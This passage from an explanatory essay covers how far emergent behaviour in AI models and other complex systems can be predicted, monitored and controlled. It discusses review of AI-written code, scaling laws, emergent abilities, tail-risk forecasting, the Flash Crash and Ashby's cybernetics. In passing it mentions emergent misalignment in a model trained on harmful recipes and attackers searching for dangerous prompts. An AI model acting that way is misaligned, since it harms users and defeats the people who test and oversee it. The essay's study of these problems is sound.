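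This result damages the sixth premise less than it seems to. The company asked for more output and got it, but it could have kept output constant and sent people home earlier, and nothing in the data shows that this would have failed. The researchers also did not ask the developers whether their days had become more or less tedious. Someone who hates writing routine code might welcome a job with twice as much reviewing, although developers in other research have described reviewing AI output as an endless stream of slop.

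More code does not lead to a proportionate increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who had adopted three generations of AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180 per cent more changes to code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more finished versions for users to install. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them, which suggests that the additional apps did little to relieve people of work.

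Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made only for illustration, the formula for combined output is

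Y = (½·U⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where U is what AI delivers, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. With U = H = 1, output is 1. Doubling U raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited U raises it by only 26 per cent. Better tools can escape this limit only by taking over part of the human stage as well.

Estimates of the time AI saves vary widely. In the earlier research that He and colleagues review, developers completed isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster in some experiments. Experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with early-2025 tools, and a public-sector study found no significant change. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the developers in the company gained only about 12 per cent when they started using AI and much more after months of use.

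None of these output figures measures relief directly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and has raised developers' output of code by 3.6 per cent. If developers produce about as much as before but write less of it themselves, they may have gained free time, or they may have spent that time instructing the AI and checking its work. To find out which, researchers would have to ask many workers to keep a diary like Licklider's before and after they adopt an agent.

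### The job that remains

Licklider noticed in 1960 that people in some automated systems were there mainly to do what engineers had failed to automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worked out the consequences for operators of industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping people do them.

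Much of the remaining work is watching the machine. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the job "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

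Operators who only watch a process also lose the skill they need in an emergency. Experienced operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly, and an expert who has only been watching may become a beginner again. Operators also need a mental picture of the current state of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to build one up, but someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

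Reviewing code is not yet the job she described, since each pull request is a new piece of work and reviewers still find plenty to correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review than human-written code. At He and colleagues' company the number of rounds did not rise, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval. If AI makes fewer mistakes in future, each review will be less likely to find one, and reviewing will become more like watching a control panel.

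Her remedies give up some of this relief. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training people. A developer's equivalent would be writing some code without AI to stay able to judge its output.

### When nobody can follow the machine

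Opaque designs are harder to monitor. Even a computer following known rules can decide too quickly for a person to check each decision in time, so the operator Bainbridge described could judge only whether the results seemed acceptable. Bainbridge therefore wanted computers that needed detailed monitoring to use methods and speeds an operator could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. An operator who disagreed with a decision could then trace it back to the point where the disagreement began. Designers cannot simply apply this advice to an evolved circuit or a trained network, because they did not choose its methods.

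People can learn which mistakes to expect from the machine, as they do with a colleague, and this experience can partly substitute for an explanation. But developers replace AI models often. Three new leading models appeared during the last eight months of He and colleagues' study, and what a reviewer had learned about one might not hold for the next.

However, an opaque machine can produce readable output. Nobody can fully explain how a language model writes a program, but a competent programmer can read and test the program. The owner of an inbox can likewise inspect the folders without knowing how the agent chose them. Opacity is a much greater problem when the product is the machine's continuing behaviour, as when software flies a plane or runs a chemical plant.

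### Letting other machines check

Machines can also do the checking that concerned Bainbridge where people can specify the check completely, as they can for a sorting network. When people can't write rules for a task, they usually can't write a complete test for it either, so the checker is likely to be another trained network, and somebody must look for its mistakes.

The company in He and colleagues' study tried this on a large scale. By the end, AI systems reviewed most pull requests, and late in the study the company began to approve some automatically. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. This is encouraging, but both measures are coarse and would miss many faults, including code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

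Often nobody reviews the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30 per cent of those from developers who run fleets of agents. The rate for those developers was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had such agents, so the agents cannot account for the whole difference. Skipping a review spares the reviewer tedious work, but it may leave somebody else to deal with the faults.

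A second machine that checks the first helps most if the two make different mistakes. If an agent misfiles 5 messages in every 100 and a checker catches 9 out of 10 mistakes, only 1 message in 200 ends up in the wrong folder. But if both come from the same model and misread the same kinds of message, the checker might catch hardly any of the mistakes.

People can check an agent's work without reading all of it. If the owner of a large shared inbox reads 300 randomly chosen messages that an agent has sorted and finds no mistakes, the agent's error rate is probably below 1 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). Reading 300 messages takes the same effort whether the agent has sorted 3,000 or 3 million, so the human share of the work shrinks as the volume grows. This relieves people of tedious work when an occasional mistake does little harm. Sampling is not enough at a chemical plant, where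 a single missed fault may cause an explosion, so an operator will still have to stay alert on quiet nights.

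## How far emergent behaviour can be predicted

How closely an operator has to watch a machine depends on how well anyone can predict it. The objection that unspecified behaviour is unpredictable could refer to any of four questions:

- What exactly will the system do next?
- How well will it perform on average?
- Which abilities will a larger version have?
- What is the worst thing it will do?

Answering one of these questions well may not help with the others. Suppose two programs each give a dangerous answer to 1 per cent of the questions people ask. One does so at random, while the other is safe on almost every subject but always dangerous on one. Although their averages are identical, anyone who discovers the bad subject can get a dangerous answer from the second program every time.

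### Systems with no short cut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its result is to go through every step. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence. Two of the 256 one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life illustrate it. Under rule 90, a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both off. Otherwise it takes the opposite state to its left neighbour. Both of these patterns start from a single cell:

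```
              rule 90               rule 30
step 0   . . . . # . . . .     . . . . # . . . .
step 1   . . . # . # . . .     . . . # # # . . .
step 2   . . # . . . # . .     . . # # . . # . .
step 3   . # . # . # . # .     . # # . # # # # .
step 4   # . . . . . . . #     # # . . # . . . #
```

The rule 90 pattern is symmetrical, so the two neighbours of the middle cell always match and the middle cell is off at every step after the start. We can therefore give its state a billion steps from now without running the rule. Under rule 30 the middle cell's first states are: on, on, off, on, on, on, off, off, on, on, off, off. Nobody has described a pattern in the sequence, so people find the millionth state by running the rule a million times. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether a much faster method exists. The irreducibility of rule 30 was therefore a conjecture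 based on failed searches, as most claims of weak emergence are.

Even here, an average is easier to predict than an exact state. In the long runs computed so far, the middle cell is on about half the time. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some automata that seem irreducible cell by cell become predictable when one groups the cells into blocks and follows only a summary of each block. As in Bedau's altered versions of the Game of Life, one can sometimes predict the larger pattern without being able to predict the details.

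Engineers rarely meet such systems. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram explains that engineers start with the behaviour they want and then look for a system that will produce it. To do this reliably, they have to restrict themselves to systems "whose behavior we can readily understand and predict", a restriction that nature doesn't have. If he is right, ordinary machines are predictable because engineers have avoided unpredictable systems. Hillis proposed dropping the restriction and keeping whatever scores well, as Thompson did with his tone circuit, so there was no reason to expect the results to be as predictable as ordinary machines.

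### What no program can check

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well a program can check other programs for unwanted behaviour. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No checking program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

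The proof relies on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no program can decide, for every program A and every input x, whether A will eventually stop when it runs on x. Suppose that somebody did have a perfect checker for the property "prints the word CRASH on some input". They could then take any A and x and write a new program, T, with two instructions:

1. Run A on x, and discard anything it prints.
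2. Print CRASH.

If A stops, T goes on to the second instruction and prints CRASH; otherwise it prints nothing. The checker's result for T would therefore show whether A stops, and Turing had shown that no program can determine this for every A. The same method works for other properties. If a program that runs for ever without printing anything lacks the property, one replaces the second instruction with a program that has it. If the silent program has the property, one tests for its absence instead.

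The theorem applies to a checker that must handle all programs, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular one. For instance, people can test a sorting network completely. A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know", though it will then reject some harmless programs. Designers can also choose programs that are easy to analyse, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds. The theorem applies equally to hand-written and evolved software, and engineers still prove useful things about some of the software they write.

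Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model choosing its next token, because that calculation has a fixed number of steps and always stops. In principle, someone could test every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Its behaviour is hard to predict because there are too many inputs to check and because training selects for a low loss, not for a design that is easy to analyse. An agent that can write and run its own programs is closer to the situation Rice described, although real computers have limited memory and their owners can set time limits.

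Anyone who has a trained network's weights, the input and the seed can find the exact next output by running the network. This helps a programmer looking for the cause of a fault, but a company deciding whether to spend a large sum on training the next model can't use this method, because that model has no weights yet.

### Smooth averages

A company in that position can predict the average error quite well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls along a simple curve as developers increase its size, its training data or the computing power they use to train it. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted curve of this kind is known as a scaling law. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, theirs was roughly

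loss = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Details such as the number of layers made little difference within a wide range.

A later version by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) covers size and data together:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to results from smaller models. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.

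Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as computing power increases, model size should grow much faster than training data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice trained their models on too little text. Other researchers later traced the discrepancy to choices such as how to count parameters and how to tune small models. So details of small experiments once caused errors in even the field's best-established kind of forecast.

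In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues examined how much those settings matter. Developers have to choose the settings, such as the step size η, before training starts, and they usually try several combinations. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations at each size, they could see no law. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned models, and a developer who tunes carelessly may not see it. Lourie and colleagues found that even with careful tuning, small errors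 compound when the curve is extended to larger models.

A forecast of the average loss also tells us little about any particular skill. Suppose that one training token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 100%, the loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to zero, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00046. The model has learned to multiply, but the change is too small to notice on a loss curve.

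### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected skills that seemed to arrive in this way. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called them emergent abilities because larger models had them and smaller ones did not. They plotted scores on eight tasks, for five families of models, against the computing used in training. On arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did not jump until 68 billion. On a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

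One failed forecast concerned the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that this type of network, or the way they had trained it, was to blame, and proposed building a different type. Google then built PaLM, a model of much the same type with 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance.

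Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right, the chance of full marks is about p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
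|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A model's steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like an ability appearing from almost nothing when only perfect answers are counted. Small tests make the jump look sharper because they often miss rare successes. At an accuracy of 0.70 per token, a model would get about one 20-token answer in 1,250 entirely right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

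The table assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. When a model adds two numbers, for instance, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. If mistakes cluster like this, a model with the same accuracy per token will get the whole answer right more often than the table shows.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they measured how many symbols of each answer were wrong, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but set many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of the reported cases used an all-or-nothing measure, either whether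 the answer exactly matched the right one or whether the model gave the right option the highest probability. When they rescored the LaMDA models with a measure that depends on the probability given to the right option, the jumps disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching can disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not let them predict the model size at which the score would rise.

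The most practical reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo argues for partial credit by pointing out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34 is. According to the same article, Jason Wei holds that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. A payment with one wrong digit is for the wrong amount, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the relevant one for anyone who wants to hand over a task, and the ability appears quite suddenly in that column.

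A sudden change can still be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. If accuracy per token does follow a smooth curve, a developer can extrapolate it and raise the result to the power of 20 to estimate how often a 20-token answer will be entirely correct. But this calculation magnifies small errors. If the developer predicts an accuracy of 0.95 per token and the model reaches 0.97, the forecast will be 36 per cent perfect answers and the actual figure will be 54 per cent. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in another sense, because Schaeffer's work did not explain how to tell which measures will show a jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic added that some jumps remain even under continuous measures.

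### Forecasting test scores

Schaeffer still found specific abilities much harder to predict than the loss, and with other colleagues he examined the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Their answer, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises it, is that accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if the three wrong options have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but not if one of them has 0.5. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the model will divide its probability among the wrong options.

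Lourie had also studied this step from loss to skill with Hu and Cho in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested models of different sizes. On only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, did performance improve smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, the score got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The trends also depended on seemingly harmless details. In one comparison, which of two text collections seemed better for training depended on which third collection the researchers used to measure the loss. A question-answering test gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that offered a different number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

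Later that year a team at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether and predicted accuracy directly from the computing power used in training. Their formula is

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where C is the computing power, and A and α are constants that differ from one test to another. With α = 0.3, to choose a value for illustration, a model that scores 1 per cent would go on to score about 10, 31, 56, 75 and 86 per cent as C increased tenfold each time. The formula thus produces a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish without any break in the underlying law.

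Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to those that used the least computing, and predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much. Over 12 tests the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school-level maths word problems. They also mention a much longer-range forecast, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average results on a programming test from models that had used a thousandth of the computing, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

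The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept their training recipe constant, whereas Lourie and colleagues compared results across recipes. More importantly, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how an ability will improve once it has begun to show. It could not have predicted that GPT-3's successors would master the Word in Context test, because every GPT-3 model still scored no better than chance.

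Commercial models are harder to predict than these experimental ones because developers keep changing their training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models trained with similar amounts of computing differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions, and that what users get also depends on post-training.

All these methods extrapolate from earlier results on a test, so they cannot forecast an ability that nobody has tested. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, observes that nobody has tested models on every task, and that trainers do not specify emergent abilities, since they train models only to predict the next word well. A model may therefore be able to do things that nobody has thought of testing.

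### Chance differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and the same data can develop different abilities because they started from different random weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of different random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, separating models that had learned a general method from those that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, although the share of successful models rose gradually. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

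Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used a continuous measure based on the loss, so strict marking alone does not explain the result. They also found a real threshold, because a network with a single layer never learned to add numbers longer than those in its training data, however wide they made it. Their results therefore support neither side of the earlier dispute completely. An ability may require a minimum size, but above that size chance partly determines whether it appears, and the jump that researchers notice may come at a much larger size.

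Averages can mislead when training runs either succeed or fail completely. If 30 per cent of runs produce a model that scores 90 per cent and the rest produce one that scores zero, the expected score is 27 per cent, which no model will get. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once needs to know the chance of success as well as the average.

There is less evidence from realistic language models, because training hundreds of them would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last layers 80 times, and trained each version further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the scores again formed two clusters, mainly because some versions never learned to answer in the required format. A model three times the size learned the format every time. *Physics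 of Language Models* (2025) reports that the test scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from scratch also vary greatly between seeds, even when the training text and its order are the same.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. In language models, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes at a given point. The researchers recorded when models learned to continue a repeated sequence, using ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, and the larger ones tended to learn it earlier.

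In each case the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply over a short stretch of training, just as some attention heads began to focus on the relevant tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task too, so the other parts it needed were evidently already in place.

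A mechanism like this can give advance warning. In a single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when a model will learn a simple form of copying, in which it predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. One of the model's attention heads must first learn to attend to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small networks with identical settings but different seeds. This head typically appeared about 975 steps before the copying ability, or roughly 15 per cent of the training, and the networks developed it in almost exactly the order in which they learned to copy. The loss gave the same order, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

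Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 out of 10 networks of a different width, and in 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But he also designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for reasons other than copying, and trained 10 networks that could not learn to copy. The rule gave a false alarm for all 10. Combining the head's activity with early signs of copying in the network's behaviour removed the false alarms. Howe claims only that his method can predict when a named ability with a known mechanism will appear in a small model. It cannot predict which unfamiliar abilities will appear.

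The order in which abilities appear may be more regular than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned a set of test tasks in a fairly consistent order, even across families trained on different data. Simple skills also seemed to combine into more complicated ones. If these patterns hold for larger models, a developer could watch for the simpler skills that usually come before a dangerous one.

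### The worst case

A forecast of which abilities a model will have leaves open how badly it might use them on rare occasions. Let Q(c) stand for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to question c, and F(τ) for the share of questions whose risk is no higher than some threshold τ. If users ask n questions, the chance that at least one of them has a higher risk than τ is

1 − F(τ)^n,

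a formula that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses to forecast the risk from questions nobody has asked yet. Suppose that one question in a million is above the threshold. A test of 1,000 questions has a chance of only about 0.1 per cent of including one, so the model will almost certainly look safe. If the public then asks 10 million questions, the chance that at least one is above the threshold is over 99.99 per cent.

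F is hard to estimate near its upper end, where a test contains few examples or none. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century, addresses this by fitting a curve to the most extreme cases observed and extending it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports using tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.67, compared with 2.37 for a simpler method. If these are natural logarithms, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about five, which is still much better than concluding that the risk is zero because a test found no failures.

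The formula assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers. *Estimating Tail Risks* checked its forecasts on 309 questions with 25 paraphrases of each, using 30 per cent of them to make the forecast and the other 70 per cent to test it, so the two sets were much alike. An attacker breaks the assumption by searching for the most dangerous question, and an innocent user may break it by stumbling on a condition that no tester tried, like the fishing trip that brought out emergent misalignment in the model trained on poisonous recipes.

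### Systems that nobody designed as a whole

The system discussed so far has been a single model trained by one developer. Banks, power grids and the internet consist of many systems that different people designed for different purposes, and no single developer can test the combination before it goes into use.

In 2004 the British government's Foresight programme asked two computer scientists, Seth Bullock and Dave Cliff, to report on emergent behaviour in information technology. According to Foresight's *Science Review Summary*, they distinguished complicated systems from complex ones. A car is complicated, but its brakes usually do what the driver expects. In a complex system, nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole directly from the properties of its parts. Removing one computer from a network may have no effect or a very large one, and the usual statistical methods work badly when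 small causes have large effects. Central control would not help, because it would slow such a system to a halt.

Bullock and Cliff wrote in their summary that emergent behaviour "is not necessarily unpredictable", and suggested that scientists might find the underlying laws within a few years. Engineers could then build products as robust as an ecosystem and as predictable as a simple machine. This was too optimistic, at least for language models. The best-known law for these models describes their average error, and more than twenty years after Bullock and Cliff wrote, Lourie and colleagues found that even this is easy to get wrong. Bullock and Cliff's advice to build better simulations was more modest and has held up better, since simulation is the remaining option when there is no short cut.

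In *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006), Jeffrey Mogul, a computer scientist at Hewlett-Packard, used "emergent misbehavior" for faults that arise from the interaction of components even though none is broken. He proposed that engineers sort these faults into recurring types, such as oscillation, deadlock (in which components wait for one another forever) and unwanted synchronisation, so that they would know what to look for.

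Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson analysed an example of unwanted synchronisation in the early 1990s. Routers, the machines that direct traffic on the internet, regularly send each other updates about which routes are open. Each router waits for a set time after dealing with one round of updates before it sends the next. The updates can synchronise even though the routers' timers start at different moments. If two routers happen to send updates at nearly the same time, each has to deal with the other's message before restarting its timer, so they restart together and send together from then on. The group takes longer over each round than a single router does, so its timing drifts until it coincides with that of other routers, which then join the group. Eventually all the routers send at once and the network regularly drops traffic.

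Floyd and Jacobson found that the change is abrupt, and that adding a single router can turn a well-spread pattern into a synchronised one. They also found that adding a large enough random delay to every timer prevents this. The type of failure and its remedy were therefore predictable, although it remained hard to predict exactly when a particular network would fail. This supports Mogul's approach, although his list can help only with types of failure that somebody has already seen.

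On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction of this "Flash Crash" that September.

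Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows an index of 500 large American companies. The program had to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The rule used high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell, largely to one another. For example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the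 program sells 9,000, although no new buyers have appeared. In one 14-second period, according to the regulators, the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in less than five minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' computers had stopped trading because price movements were outside their normal limits, leaving only absurd offers for some shares, which nobody had expected to be used. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

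CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, soon disputed the regulators' account. It replied that the fund's sales made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running, and it considered the order a legitimate hedge and not the cause of the crash. Those figures don't rule out the feedback that the regulators described, because a small order can start a large price movement when other traders are nervous. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the regulators' detailed trading records and concluded that the high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it.

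In 2015 the US authorities offered a further cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to push down the price of E-Mini contracts by placing huge sell orders that he meant to cancel. On the day of the crash, such orders at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and "spoofing", as this practice is called. But he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who analysed the trading data in 2017, thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and put more weight on the state of the market and the fund's clumsy selling. The authorities and these researchers disagreed about the cause even though they had detailed records of the orders and trades, which nobody has before a crash.

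## Whether people can control what they do not understand

Controlling a system means keeping its outcomes within bounds that somebody has chosen. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees Celsius. The tenant who set it may not know how it works, and cannot predict when the heating will come on next Tuesday because that depends on the weather. People can therefore control a system without knowing how it works or predicting its behaviour in detail, as Kelly's shepherd does.

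Virgo and colleagues define a good regulator exactly, using the set G of acceptable states of a machine and its surroundings. The machine is a good regulator if G contains some set of states that the whole system never leaves once it is in one of them. The starting state matters, since a driver who can hold a car on an icy bend at 20 kilometres an hour may be unable to at 80. Somebody also has to choose G, because nothing in the physics of a thermostat makes 22 degrees a better result than 12.

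### How many responses a controller needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published in 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated control as a game. The world makes a move, which he called a disturbance, the controller answers with a response, and a table gives the outcome. Here is a table with eight disturbances and two responses:

```
disturbance    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
response A     a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
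response B     e  f  g  h  a  b  c  d
```

A controller that always gives response A gets eight different outcomes. If it gives A to disturbances 1 to 4 and B to the others, it gets only a, b, c and d. No strategy can get fewer than four outcomes from any table of this size in which no outcome appears twice under the same response, because each outcome can then result from at most two of the eight disturbances, one under each response.

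In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If V is the number of possibilities measured in bits, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

which in the example is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. This is a fact about tables, so no new invention can get round it.

Information limits control in the same way, because the controller has to know which disturbance it is facing. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's manoeuvres can vary by 10 million, so he cannot counter everything the enemy might do, however good his judgment is.

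The law is less discouraging than it looks for anyone in charge of a program that acts thousands of times a minute, because it assumes that different disturbances never lead to the same outcome under the same response. In practice they often do. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short online summary, subtracts a further term for this, which it calls buffering. An off switch is the extreme case, because it stops the machine whatever the machine was doing. Somebody who understands nothing about the machine can therefore reduce millions of possible outcomes to one. The switch is only useful if somebody notices in time that it is needed, and if stopping the machine is acceptable, as it is for a robot that collects rubbish but not for flight software at 10,000 metres.

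### Whether a controller needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved that a good controller needs a model of what it controls. If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", people could not control an opaque machine well without a model of it.

Let S be the state of the system, R the controller's response and Z the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a controller optimal if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

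H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal controller always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

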